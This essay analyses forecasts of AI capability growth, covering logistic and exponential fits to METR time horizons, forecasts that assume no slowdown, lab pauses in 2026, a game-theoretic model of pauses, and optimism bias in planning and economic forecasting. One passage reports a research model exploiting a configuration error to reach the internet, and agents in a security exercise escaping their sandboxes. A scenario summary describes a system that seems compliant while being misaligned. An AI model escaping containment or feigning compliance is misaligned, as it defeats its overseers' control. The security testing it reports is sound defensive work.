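The logistic curve was fitted to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art on its original task set, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve with the smallest squared errors, measured in minutes, had its inflection point on 6 June 2025.

The paper doesn't state the ceiling, but one can estimate it from the inflection point. On METR's original tasks, o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 94 minutes and Grok 4 (July 2025) had 109, so the curve must have been at about 100 minutes in early June. The ceiling is then about 200 minutes.

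The data did show some slowing. The horizon's doubling time was 105 days from o1 in December 2024 to o3 in April 2025, and 247 days from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Some of that slowing came from the choice of tasks. Between o3 and GPT-5, the doubling time was 204 days on the original tasks but 137 days on the larger set that METR released on 29 January 2026, eleven days before the preprint's date.

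The remaining slowing may come from the tasks rather than from slower improvement in the models. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so horizons grow more easily inside that range than above it. METR's frontier models passed 30 minutes around the end of 2024, so some slowing in 2025 was to be expected even without a plateau.

Ge and colleagues also built a second model, which offers a reason for growth to stop:

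horizon = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here b is the ability of the base model, r is the quality of its reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are weights. r applies only to models trained to reason before answering. Both b and r follow logistic curves over time. As base ability levels off, gains in reasoning keep the horizon growing, so the product can look like one long exponential. The fit puts the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. After that, the horizon levels off unless there is another breakthrough of similar size.

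Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version of their model, a plain product of evenly spaced logistic curves. The growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates, and each factor's rate falls towards zero as it passes its inflection point. For example, two factors that each start with a growth rate of 1 give a combined rate of 2, then about 1, then nearly 0. Staggered technologies can therefore prolong growth, but the growth of such a product can only slow down. METR's horizons, however, have grown faster since 2024. The fitted model can accommodate a speed-up because its term 1 + γ₂r hardly grows at first and then rises quickly, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

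### What the errors measure

Ge and colleagues compare five curves by their mean squared error on the horizon. The last column shows the square root, which is the typical error in minutes.

| Curve | What the fit aimed at | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Horizons in minutes | 27.37 | 5.2 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | Success on tasks | 203.69 | 14.3 |
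| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 339.93 | 18.4 |
| Base and reasoning, both splines (flexible curves) | Success on tasks | 511.80 | 22.6 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | Success on tasks | 2,874.67 | 53.6 |

The logistic curves have clearly better scores, but the differences in the table reflect the fitting procedures as well as the shapes of the curves. The single logistic is the only curve that the researchers fitted to minimise this score. The last row shows how much that matters. With γ₂ at zero, the exponential version of the two-part model is the same as METR's exponential, so fitting it to minimise this score would have given 340 or lower. Its actual score was more than eight times higher. Ge and colleagues say that the comparison isn't fair.

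Measuring errors in minutes also means that the oldest models have almost no effect on the fit. An error of 10% on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 173 minutes, adds about 300 to the sum of squares. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), and a curve that put it at five minutes would add only 25.

As a rough illustration, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 200 minutes and an inflection point on 6 June 2025 that passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about six seconds. METR measured 5.4 minutes on the same tasks. The error is only about five minutes, but it is a factor of about fifty, so a curve like this fits the older models very badly on a logarithmic scale.

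A forecaster in 2026 may have little reason to care about GPT-4, but the newest horizons are also the least certain. On the original tasks, METR's interval was 213 minutes wide for GPT-5 and 8 minutes wide for GPT-4. Minimising squared errors in minutes treats the two measurements as equally precise, so the least certain points strongly influence the curve.

The curves also differ in flexibility. The exponential has two adjustable numbers, the single logistic has three, and the logistic version of the two-part model has six for its trend alone. Ge and colleagues calculated every error on the same 15 AI models they had used to fit the curves, and a more flexible curve will usually do better on such a test whether or not its shape is right. They acknowledge this too, and say that only new AI models can show which curve forecasts better.

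Their broader claim doesn't depend on any of these choices. The forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's newer data using the results on individual tasks, which avoids the problem of errors in minutes. It compares four shapes for how ability grows: a straight line (which means exponential growth in the horizon), two curves that can speed up, and an S-curve. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. The straight line reaches one-month tasks around September 2028, the fastest of the others reaches them around November 2027, and the S-curve almost never does.

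A METR researcher replied that the full data back to 2019 would probably favour exponential growth or something slightly faster. The post's author then refitted the four shapes to all the data, and they still fit almost equally well. This near-tie is good evidence that exponential forecasts are fragile, which is what Ge and colleagues say they set out to show, but it is not evidence that a plateau is near. The version of their paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, nevertheless has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

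### What happened to the forecast

When the preprint came out, METR had already published an estimate above the implied ceiling of 200 minutes. It had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its tracker on 19 December 2025, with a horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks. The interval was 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone couldn't rule out the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 followed on 20 February 2026, with a horizon of about 12 hours and an interval that started at 5 hours. That measurement used the newer task set, which gave some models longer horizons than the old one, with reported increases of up to 55%. Adjusting for an increase of 55% would reduce the 12 hours to about 7.7, which is still more than twice the ceiling.

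The two-part model is harder to judge because it didn't predict a plateau until after June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, it would have been about six hours by then, half of what METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The model's forecast was therefore probably too low well before the predicted plateau. It could have caught up only partly, since a logistic curve can at most double after its inflection point. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours on these tasks unreliable, so they can't show whether growth slowed in the summer of 2026.

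The best-known reply, Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, gives the paper first place in a "Hall of Fame" of S-curves that people saw too early. Second place goes to forecasters who predicted year after year that solar installations would level off, and third to UN projections in which falling birth rates soon stop falling. The post argues that although every exponential ends, it needn't end when someone analyses it.

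The post also proposes that people who don't understand what drives a trend should, by default, expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, AI progress had been on its trend for seven years, so the median forecast is seven more. Under the distribution the post assumes, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%.

The rule is sensitive to the starting date. The post says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, and there is good evidence that it changed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Counting from then gives about two years of history and roughly a 50% chance of another change within the next two. That change could go in either direction, so the chance of a plateau is lower. Still, the trend looks much less stable on this count than the 22% suggests. The post also recommends relying on real information about compute,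 spending or research methods instead of the rule when it is available.

The failed forecast doesn't make a later plateau much less likely. Its failure ruled out a ceiling of about 200 minutes and an inflection point in June 2025, but a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours would have looked almost the same as an exponential over the same period. Similarly, the failed forecasts of an oil peak didn't show that oil was unlimited. The failure does count against the method, and a logistic fit to newer horizons that puts the inflection point in the recent past is likely to have the same bias.

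### The pretraining wall

Ge and colleagues recall that, before reasoning models, many researchers believed capabilities were levelling off. In 2024 and 2025, the claim was often that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had hit a wall. The two-part model has an inflection point for base ability in November 2024, which is in effect the same claim with a date attached.

Whatever happened to pretraining, overall capabilities didn't level off. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at four measures using data up to April. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the models available at each date, then checked how well each curve predicted the models of the next six months. Ge and colleagues lacked the data to run this kind of test.

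Progress had sped up on three of the measures: METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematical ability, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best forecasts came from fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and to the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. None of the eight curves had a ceiling, so Epoch AI didn't test an S-curve directly, but the separate lines could have shown slower growth for reasoning models instead of faster growth.

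The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems where models get five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted it best, so progress there was steady. Epoch AI cautions that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have trained their models hardest. Progress in other areas could have been slower without these measures showing it.

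The date of the speed-up is less certain than its direction. In a reply to the forum post on METR's data, Korenblit fitted a trend with one bend, which fell in early 2024, several months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. The bent line fitted barely better than a straight one. Epoch AI notes that several changes came close together, including more inference compute and more reinforcement learning. "Reasoning" in the two-part model may therefore stand for several techniques, each with its own limits, and there is little reason to expect one logistic curve to describe them all.

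The people who expected a wall were wrong mainly because they assumed that no new source of progress would follow pretraining. The two-part model makes the same assumption about reasoning, while METR's exponential implicitly assumes that breakthroughs will keep arriving about as often as before. Past time horizons can't be used to tell which assumption is right. Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the technology.

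According to Astral Codex Ten, the air speed record rose through three or four generations of engine, each of which reached its limit before a better one replaced it. The last was the ramjet, at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. Someone who predicted a permanent plateau at the end of each generation would have been wrong every time but the last. To do better, they would have needed to know what engineers could build next and whether anyone would pay for it.

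## Deliberate slowdowns and forecasts that assume none

Many forecasters would rather not guess whether a company's board or a president will decide to slow AI down. They can openly set the question aside by stating a condition, such as that nobody slows down on purpose. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI Futures Model and the scenario *AI 2027*, adopted a condition like this in August 2026. In November it forecast that, if the condition held, AI would probably be able to take over AI research in 2027, and it urged companies to slow down deliberately.

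### Conditional on full speed

The August wording comes from an appendix by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They admitted that the group hadn't been clear about what it was forecasting. Its supplementary materials implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about this, and some were assuming the opposite. From then on, their forecasts would be "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible". They thought this was more informative than trying to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown.

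This makes the group's older dates harder to compare with its newer ones. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. (A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.) Any change between April and August could be partly due to the new condition.

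Assuming no deliberate slowdown still leaves plenty of other uncertainty in the forecast. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, and he cut that to 60%, partly to account for unknown problems the model might omit. He also thought poor alignment could become the bottleneck for coding. That case is hard to classify, because a company that holds back a model it can't trust is slowing down by choice but also lacks a technology it needs.

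Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used a looser condition in November, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of this before 2029. They changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Even under the assumption of no substantial deliberate slowdown, the methods behind the new forecast give dates ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

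There is a good case for leaving deliberate slowdowns out of capability forecasts. A government deciding whether to impose a pause needs to know what will happen without one, and it can't learn that from a forecast that already includes its likely response. Political responses are also very hard to predict. After the heads of several leading laboratories backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump had answered "whoever wins AI wins" and that a Chinese newspaper saw the call as an attempt to hold China back. He concluded that the slowdown wasn't going to happen, but by the end of November Anthropic had announced that it was delaying a training run.

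Readers tend to overlook the assumption that there will be no slowdown, though, and the forecasters don't always make it clear. The November update is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The blogger therandomarchivist then wrote in *2027* that several leading forecasters "now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027", without mentioning a slowdown.

A condition can also make a forecast impossible to score. Taken literally, the August condition failed almost at once, because OpenAI announced two days later that it had paused some of its training. The November wording would still hold after a short pause. But if developers stopped for six months in 2027 and no superhuman researcher appeared, nobody could tell whether the forecast had been wrong.

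### Putting the slowdown back

An unconditional forecast is a weighted average:

P = (1 − s) · p₀ + s · p₁

Here s is the chance of a slowdown, p₀ is the chance of reaching some capability by a given date without one, and p₁ is the chance with one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of a slowdown, a 50% chance of reaching the capability by 2028 without one, and a 15% chance with one. The overall chance is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 36%.

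Quoting the 50% as the overall chance of the event overstates that chance by 14 percentage points, because the 50% assumes no slowdown. It would be the overall chance only if a slowdown were impossible or would make no difference.

The forecaster also has to use the same slowdown for s and p₁. A two-week pause is much more likely than a two-year one, but it might lower the chance only from 50% to 49%. Combining the high probability of a short pause with the large effect of a long one would make the forecast chance far too low. It is better to estimate several lengths separately and add up the results.

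A subtler mistake is to use the technical forecast as p₀, the chance of reaching the capability if there is no slowdown. Suppose the capability is technically within reach by 2028 in half of all possible futures. People slow development down in 70% of these fast futures, because the systems frighten them, and in 10% of the others. The technical forecast is still 50% and the overall chance of a slowdown is still 40%. However, 60% of all futures have no slowdown, and only 15% are both fast and without one, so p₀ is 15/60, or 25%. If p₁ remains 15%, the overall chance of reaching the capability by 2028 is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 21%, whereas using the technical forecast as p₀ gives 36%.

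To calculate the average, we need the chance of the capability in futures where no slowdown actually occurs. "As fast as is technically feasible" sounds more like a forecast of what would happen if nobody could slow down. The two are equal only if fast progress doesn't make a slowdown more or less likely.

Greater AI capability probably makes a deliberate slowdown more likely. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Amodei did not sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and that he has since said the models of that time were too weak to act coherently in the world. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI had been advancing so quickly since about the summer. Capable systems also make winning the AI race more valuable, as Trump's answer suggests, so the link may be weaker than in the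 example. If slowdowns are most likely when capabilities are highest, the condition that no slowdown occurs excludes them where they matter most.

### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a story about superhuman AI with two endings, "race" and "slowdown". They finished the race ending first, then wrote a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises. The leading developer finds signs that its most advanced system, Agent-4, is misaligned although it appears to comply. The developer keeps using Agent-4 in the race ending, while in the slowdown ending it responds to the warning by slowing down and building systems that it can check more easily.

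The slowdown in AI 2027 is a decision about a system that already works. Both endings assume that someone has built Agent-4 by then, and a person who expects a plateau doubts that assumption. The slowdown ending may show that AI 2027 considered political restraint, but it doesn't answer that doubt.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), published with *AI 2027*, estimated about a year from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, assuming that the coder arrived in March 2027 and that training compute stopped growing. Adding that year to March 2027 gives the scenario's schedule, not a prediction of when superintelligence will arrive. Readers seem to have treated the scenario's main date as a prediction. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

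### The pauses of 2026

Developers did slow down in 2026, but only briefly.

| Developer | What stopped or waited | How long | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Training of GPT-6 Astra | Just over two weeks | Limited release in September |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
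| Anthropic, announced in November | A pretraining run | Six weeks | Other research continued |

The restart date in the second row comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), although The Indian Express still described the run as on hold in mid-September. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

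OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then set teams of AI agents to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found and restarted with internet access blocked. It disclosed the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

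The new safeguards may slow OpenAI's progress more than the pauses did. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company expected its new monitoring to add about 20% to the compute used by the work being monitored. If that applied to all of its research, the same chips would do about 17% less work. With compute growing fourfold a year, OpenAI would take about seven weeks to make up the difference, while its two training pauses of known length total less than four weeks.

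The two pauses should not be visible in the measured trends. If the time horizon doubles every four months and the pauses stopped all progress for 26 days, the horizon would be about 14% shorter than without them, which is well within METR's margin of error for recent models. METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up can't show that the pauses had no effect, because it doesn't cover OpenAI and predates Anthropic's delay.

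Anthropic's latest steps would also cause only short delays, according to estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). In the AI Futures Model, starting the pretraining run six weeks later delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, presumably because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic has also committed, as an experiment, to waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for AI research. Doing this throughout the takeoff, when AI increasingly automates its own development, would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

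Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. In Lifland's model, this delays the superhuman researcher milestone by about two months and the white-collar work milestone by three and a half to five months. The model assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The delay is still much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

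Amodei (2026) still opposes a full stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants companies to pause while governments negotiate an international deal.

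Published probabilities for such a pause are hard to find. In August, the AI Futures Project chose not to estimate one. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and says that joint action by laboratories or governments would lengthen timelines, but he doesn't say how likely such action is. Others have given opinions without numbers, such as the columnist in Semafor's *View* who likened the AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint US–China pause to a fairy tale. Readers who want an unconditional date therefore have to supply the probability of a pause, s, themselves.

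### What a pause buys while compute grows

They also need to know how much delay a pause would cause, which is usually less than its length. Chips keep arriving during a pause unless someone stops that too, so research is faster afterwards. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this with

dF/dt = φ(F) · (x · K)^ε

F is capability, which runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at AI better than top human experts at everything. K is computing capacity, x is the share of it that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is the extra speed that research gets from better models. The exponent ε measures how much additional compute helps. Gan sets ε to one half and assumes compute doubles every six months, so the capacity to do research doubles every year. Going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months at full speed. He stresses that these inputs are illustrative and that the results describe a scenario.

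The table follows from his formula if the pause starts as soon as the Automated Coder arrives.

| Length of pause (months) | Time from restart to F = 1 (months) | Net delay (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0 | 0 |
| 12 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| 24 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| 36 | 3.6 | 21.6 |

On these inputs, a forecaster who adds a year to the date for a one-year pause assumes more than twice the real delay. If compute also stopped growing during the pause, the delay would be the full year. That could happen if investors lost interest or an agreement required it. This may be a reason to prefer Lifland's approach of capping the compute used for AI research over Amodei's approach of blocking dangerous models.

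A pause also gives researchers more time to work on safety, and that benefit remains even as compute grows. In Gan's scenario, one year of safety research at the ordinary rate cuts the monthly danger at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds.

Compute growth during a pause erodes each country's ability to trust the other. If two countries pause together with one six months behind, the follower would at first need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen frontier. It takes longer than six because most of the follower's progress comes from picking up the leader's methods, and fewer remain to pick up as it gets closer. After a year of the pause, the follower has more chips and needs only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the visible gap hasn't changed. Inspectors who take ten months to detect cheating would therefore catch it in time at the start of the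 pause but not a year later.

Gan's condition for an agreement that both countries would join and keep is

ξ / w ≤ G / η

The left side is the monitoring needed to deter cheating, which rises with the temptation to cheat, ξ, and falls as the time to respond, w, increases. The right side is the most monitoring a country would accept, given its gain from cooperating, G, and the cost of monitoring, η. With Gan's values of 0.383 for ξ, 1.5 for G and 27 for η, w has to be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that after 18.9 months, at which point the agreement is no longer worth its cost.

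That date depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the countries never sign. If compute doubles every three months, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. With the original inputs, a commitment to equal, verified safety research extends the agreement to month 25.5, because it makes cooperation safer and hence more attractive. The AI Futures Project's plan calls for a five-year pause, longer than any of these.

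Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to national survival and strategic control. The shrinking response time is more credible than any of the dates, since it requires only that the follower's compute keep growing while both countries' capabilities stay frozen. The pause's effect on safety is even less certain. With a two-year joint pause, the chance of catastrophe is 7% if the first country to complete the takeoff also ends the danger from the other, but 79% if the other country also completes its takeoff.

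## Optimism bias and neglected pessimistic scenarios

The AI Futures Project intentionally left deliberate slowdowns out of its forecasts, but people also leave bad outcomes out of their predictions without meaning to. Psychologists have measured this in students predicting when they would finish their own work, and economists have found something similar in forecasts of recessions. AI forecasters have made large errors in both directions, so their track record doesn't show that AI forecasts consistently run too fast or that readers should push every date back by a standard amount. The psychological findings apply better to developers' predictions about their own schedules and safeguards.

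### Honest errors and deliberate ones

Optimism bias is a systematic tendency to predict better outcomes than occur. A single late project isn't evidence of it, since an unbiased planner will be late about half the time. The planning fallacy, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named in 1979, is a kind of optimism bias in which people believe that their own project will go to plan although they know that most similar projects ran late. Strategic misrepresentation is different because the planner knows roughly what the project will cost and gives a lower figure to get it approved.

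Different causes can produce the same overrun. In 1957 the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected it to open in 1963 and cost $7 million, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) retells the story and adds that the backers of such projects may deliberately understate costs, or may adopt new technology that turns out to be harder than they expected. Nobody can tell from the budget and the final bill alone what caused the overrun.

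Unintentional optimism and deliberate misrepresentation need different remedies. If a planner has neglected the record of past projects, showing it to him may help. A planner who is misleading his funders already knows the record, and he will change his figures only if someone checks them and penalizes him for being wrong.

### Students' worst cases

Buehler and his colleagues studied honest errors in forecasting by choosing small tasks with no funders to persuade. They telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would submit it. They also asked for a best-case date, assuming no trouble at all, and a worst-case date, assuming the work went as badly as it could.

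| Prediction | Average days predicted | Share who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, not counting four who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true average was longer. About half the students missed their worst-case dates, which were supposed to assume that everything would go wrong. Nearly everyone should meet a date like that, so these dates were reasonable as median forecasts but too early as worst cases.

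Still, students who expected to take longer than others usually did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Someone who knew the size of the bias could therefore have corrected for it and made good use of the predictions.

A second study tested whether the students were just trying to look good. The researchers told some of 104 students that their predictions would be compared with their results, and told the rest only that the study was about what students do. Both groups were equally optimistic. On average, they expected to finish an academic project in 5.8 days and took 10.7. They were 74% certain of meeting their predictions for these projects, and met 37% of them. This is decent evidence against misrepresentation, though the students reported their own finishing times and lost nothing by being wrong.

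The researchers then asked other students to think aloud while predicting. About 71% of their remarks concerned plans for the task, 3% possible problems, and 7% past experience. When asked, most could remember missing an earlier prediction, but they tended to blame something temporary. A student who blames a late essay on a broken computer may see little reason to expect the next one to be late.

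An obvious fix for optimism bias is to make people think about what could go wrong. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) had each student write a realistic, best-case or worst-case account of how they would complete an assignment. The students then said when they would finish if events went as described, and afterward when they actually expected to finish.

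| Account written | Problems mentioned | Finish if the account came true | Real prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 0.5 | 1.4 days early | 1.1 days early |
| Best case | 0.1 | 2.4 days early | 1.5 days early |
| Worst case | 5.9 | 0.7 days late | 1.4 days early |

Students who had just described about six things that could go wrong predicted about the same finish date as everyone else. Their realistic accounts also closely resembled best cases. Across all three groups, 20% of students missed the deadline, though none had expected to.

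The students may have ignored the worst cases because they found them far-fetched, and outside raters also judged them less plausible. Newby-Clark and his colleagues tested this in an experiment on tax returns by asking people for optimistic or pessimistic accounts that were either plausible or implausible. Plausibility made no difference to the predictions of people who wrote pessimistic accounts, but those who wrote a plausible optimistic account predicted finishing about a week earlier than those who wrote an implausible one.

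Other students who read the same accounts took the pessimistic ones seriously. They expected writers of optimistic accounts to finish 22 days before the tax deadline and writers of pessimistic ones to finish 6 days before it. Newby-Clark and colleagues take this as a sign that the writers were motivated to discount their own pessimistic scenarios, since the observers had no stake in the result.

Taking the pessimistic scenarios seriously didn't make the observers accurate, though. Where the researchers could check, people who had written pessimistic scenarios finished about 13 days early, while their observers had expected them to finish 6 days early. The writers' own predictions of 14 to 16 days were closer. In two of the earlier experiments, however, the dates from pessimistic scenarios were more accurate than those from optimistic ones. The fact that people neglect their own pessimistic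 scenarios therefore doesn't show that those scenarios are right.

### Economists and recessions

Forecasts of economic growth are the closest well-documented parallel to AI forecasts that leave out a slowdown. Most of the forecasters play no part in causing recessions, they publish dated numerical forecasts, and there have been enough recessions to check those forecasts against.

An early study by Prakash Loungani, an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), covers 63 countries and 72 cases in which a country's output fell over a year (Loungani, 2001; summarised in Loungani and Trehan, 2002, *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn*). In 70 of those cases, the average private forecast made in April of the previous year predicted growth. In an earlier version of the study, Loungani (2000) called the record of failure "virtually unblemished". According to a commentary on the IMF's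 website, about a quarter of forecasts still predicted growth two months before a recession began.

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, repeated the exercise for 1992 to 2014 and also counted false alarms. Of the 1,306 country-years in their data, 153 were recessions.

| Date of the private forecasts | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms | Average overestimate of growth in recession years (percentage points) |
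|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 |

At the earliest forecast date, forecasters predicted a recession about 1% of the time, while recessions occurred 12% of the time. The IMF's forecasts were nearly identical.

A forecaster with no bias could produce much the same table, even though it looks extremely optimistic. Suppose output falls by 3% in 12% of years and grows by 4% in the rest, and nobody can tell in advance which years will be which. Average growth is about 3.2%, so an unbiased forecaster predicts 3.2% every year. She overestimates growth by about 6 points in recession years and underestimates it by 0.8 points in other years, and the errors cancel. She never predicts a recession because it is never the most likely outcome.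 If she makes a mistake, it is publishing a single number without saying that there is a one-in-eight chance of a much worse outcome.

Forecasts of booms also count against simple optimism as the explanation. An and colleagues found that forecasters missed years of unusually fast growth too. Even in December of a boom year, the average forecast was about 1.5 points too low. Forecasters seem to have expected near-normal growth and been slow to revise their forecasts, whichever way the economy was heading.

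Forecasters revised too slowly. If they had used all their information at once, one revision wouldn't help to predict the next. In the private forecasts, a downward revision of one point between October and April was followed on average by another of about 0.35 points by the next October. In recession years, revisions were larger and did not detectably predict later ones, but forecasters had started so far from the outcome that they still caught up late. A VoxEU column reports that forecasters started cutting their forecasts earlier before recessions that came with banking crises, but even their final forecasts were far too high.

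The evidence of real optimism is better for longer-term forecasts. In *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts*, Celasun, Lee and colleagues (2021) found little bias in the IMF's short-term forecasts for 2004 to 2017, but the forecasts for two to five years ahead tended to be too high. In up to half of countries, these longer-term forecasts were less accurate than predicting average growth. The period includes the global financial crisis, so bad luck may explain some of the bias.

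Why forecasters miss recessions is still unclear. Loungani and Trehan mention that clients may dislike gloomy forecasts and that forecasters prefer to stay close to the consensus, where being wrong has milder consequences. Clients' preferences can't be the whole explanation, because the IMF's economists have different incentives and make the same errors. An and colleagues lean slightly towards a lack of information as the explanation, partly because forecasters also miss booms.

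An AI forecast that follows one expected path is more likely to miss a slowdown the more years it covers. Suppose AI slowdowns were as common as recession years, with a 12% chance each year independent of the last. A forecast that assumes no slowdown would usually be right for next year, but it would be wrong almost half the time over five years, because the chance of at least one slowdown is 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47%.

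Nobody knows whether 12% is close to the right figure for AI, because AI forecasters have hardly any comparable slowdowns to study, whereas economists have hundreds of recessions. A recession is also a fall in output, while AI progress can slow a lot without capabilities falling. Economists do notice when growth is weakening, so they might predict slowdowns better than they predict recessions.

Recessions usually end within a year. Loungani and Trehan found that forecasts of recoveries in industrialised countries were quite accurate because forecasters assumed a quick return to growth. The same assumption failed in Britain in 1991 and 1992, when the recession lasted into a second year. An AI plateau caused by a lack of money or ideas could last much longer than a recession, so a forecaster who includes a slowdown but assumes a quick recovery may still be too optimistic about progress.

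The most important difference between economists and AI commentators is in their false alarms. At the earliest forecast date, economists missed 148 recessions and raised 8 false alarms. Nobody has made such a count for AI, but people have repeatedly announced plateaus that didn't happen, including the supposed pretraining wall and the turning point that Ge and colleagues dated to June 2025. A correction that makes economists more willing to predict downturns could make some AI commentators' forecasts less accurate.

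### Correcting a forecast with past cases

If planners neglect the record of similar projects, someone can put the record back in. Reference class forecasting, which the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg developed from Kahneman and Tversky's ideas, does this in a fixed order. The forecaster picks a reference class, meaning a set of comparable past cases, and looks up how far each one overran its estimate. She then decides how much risk of an overrun she can accept and raises her own estimate accordingly:

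corrected estimate = original estimate × (1 + u)

Here u is the overrun that a chosen share of past projects stayed within. For a 50% chance of keeping to the budget, she uses the median overrun.

Edinburgh's planned second tram line was an early use of reference class forecasting. Its planners put the basic cost at £255 million and added about £64 million, or 25%, for things going wrong. Among past rail projects in Flyvbjerg's data, half overran by 40% or less and four-fifths by 57% or less. Applying those overruns to the basic cost gives a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it and £400 million for an 80% chance. By this standard, the planners' total of roughly £320 million was more likely than not to be too low, although it already included a margin for optimism.

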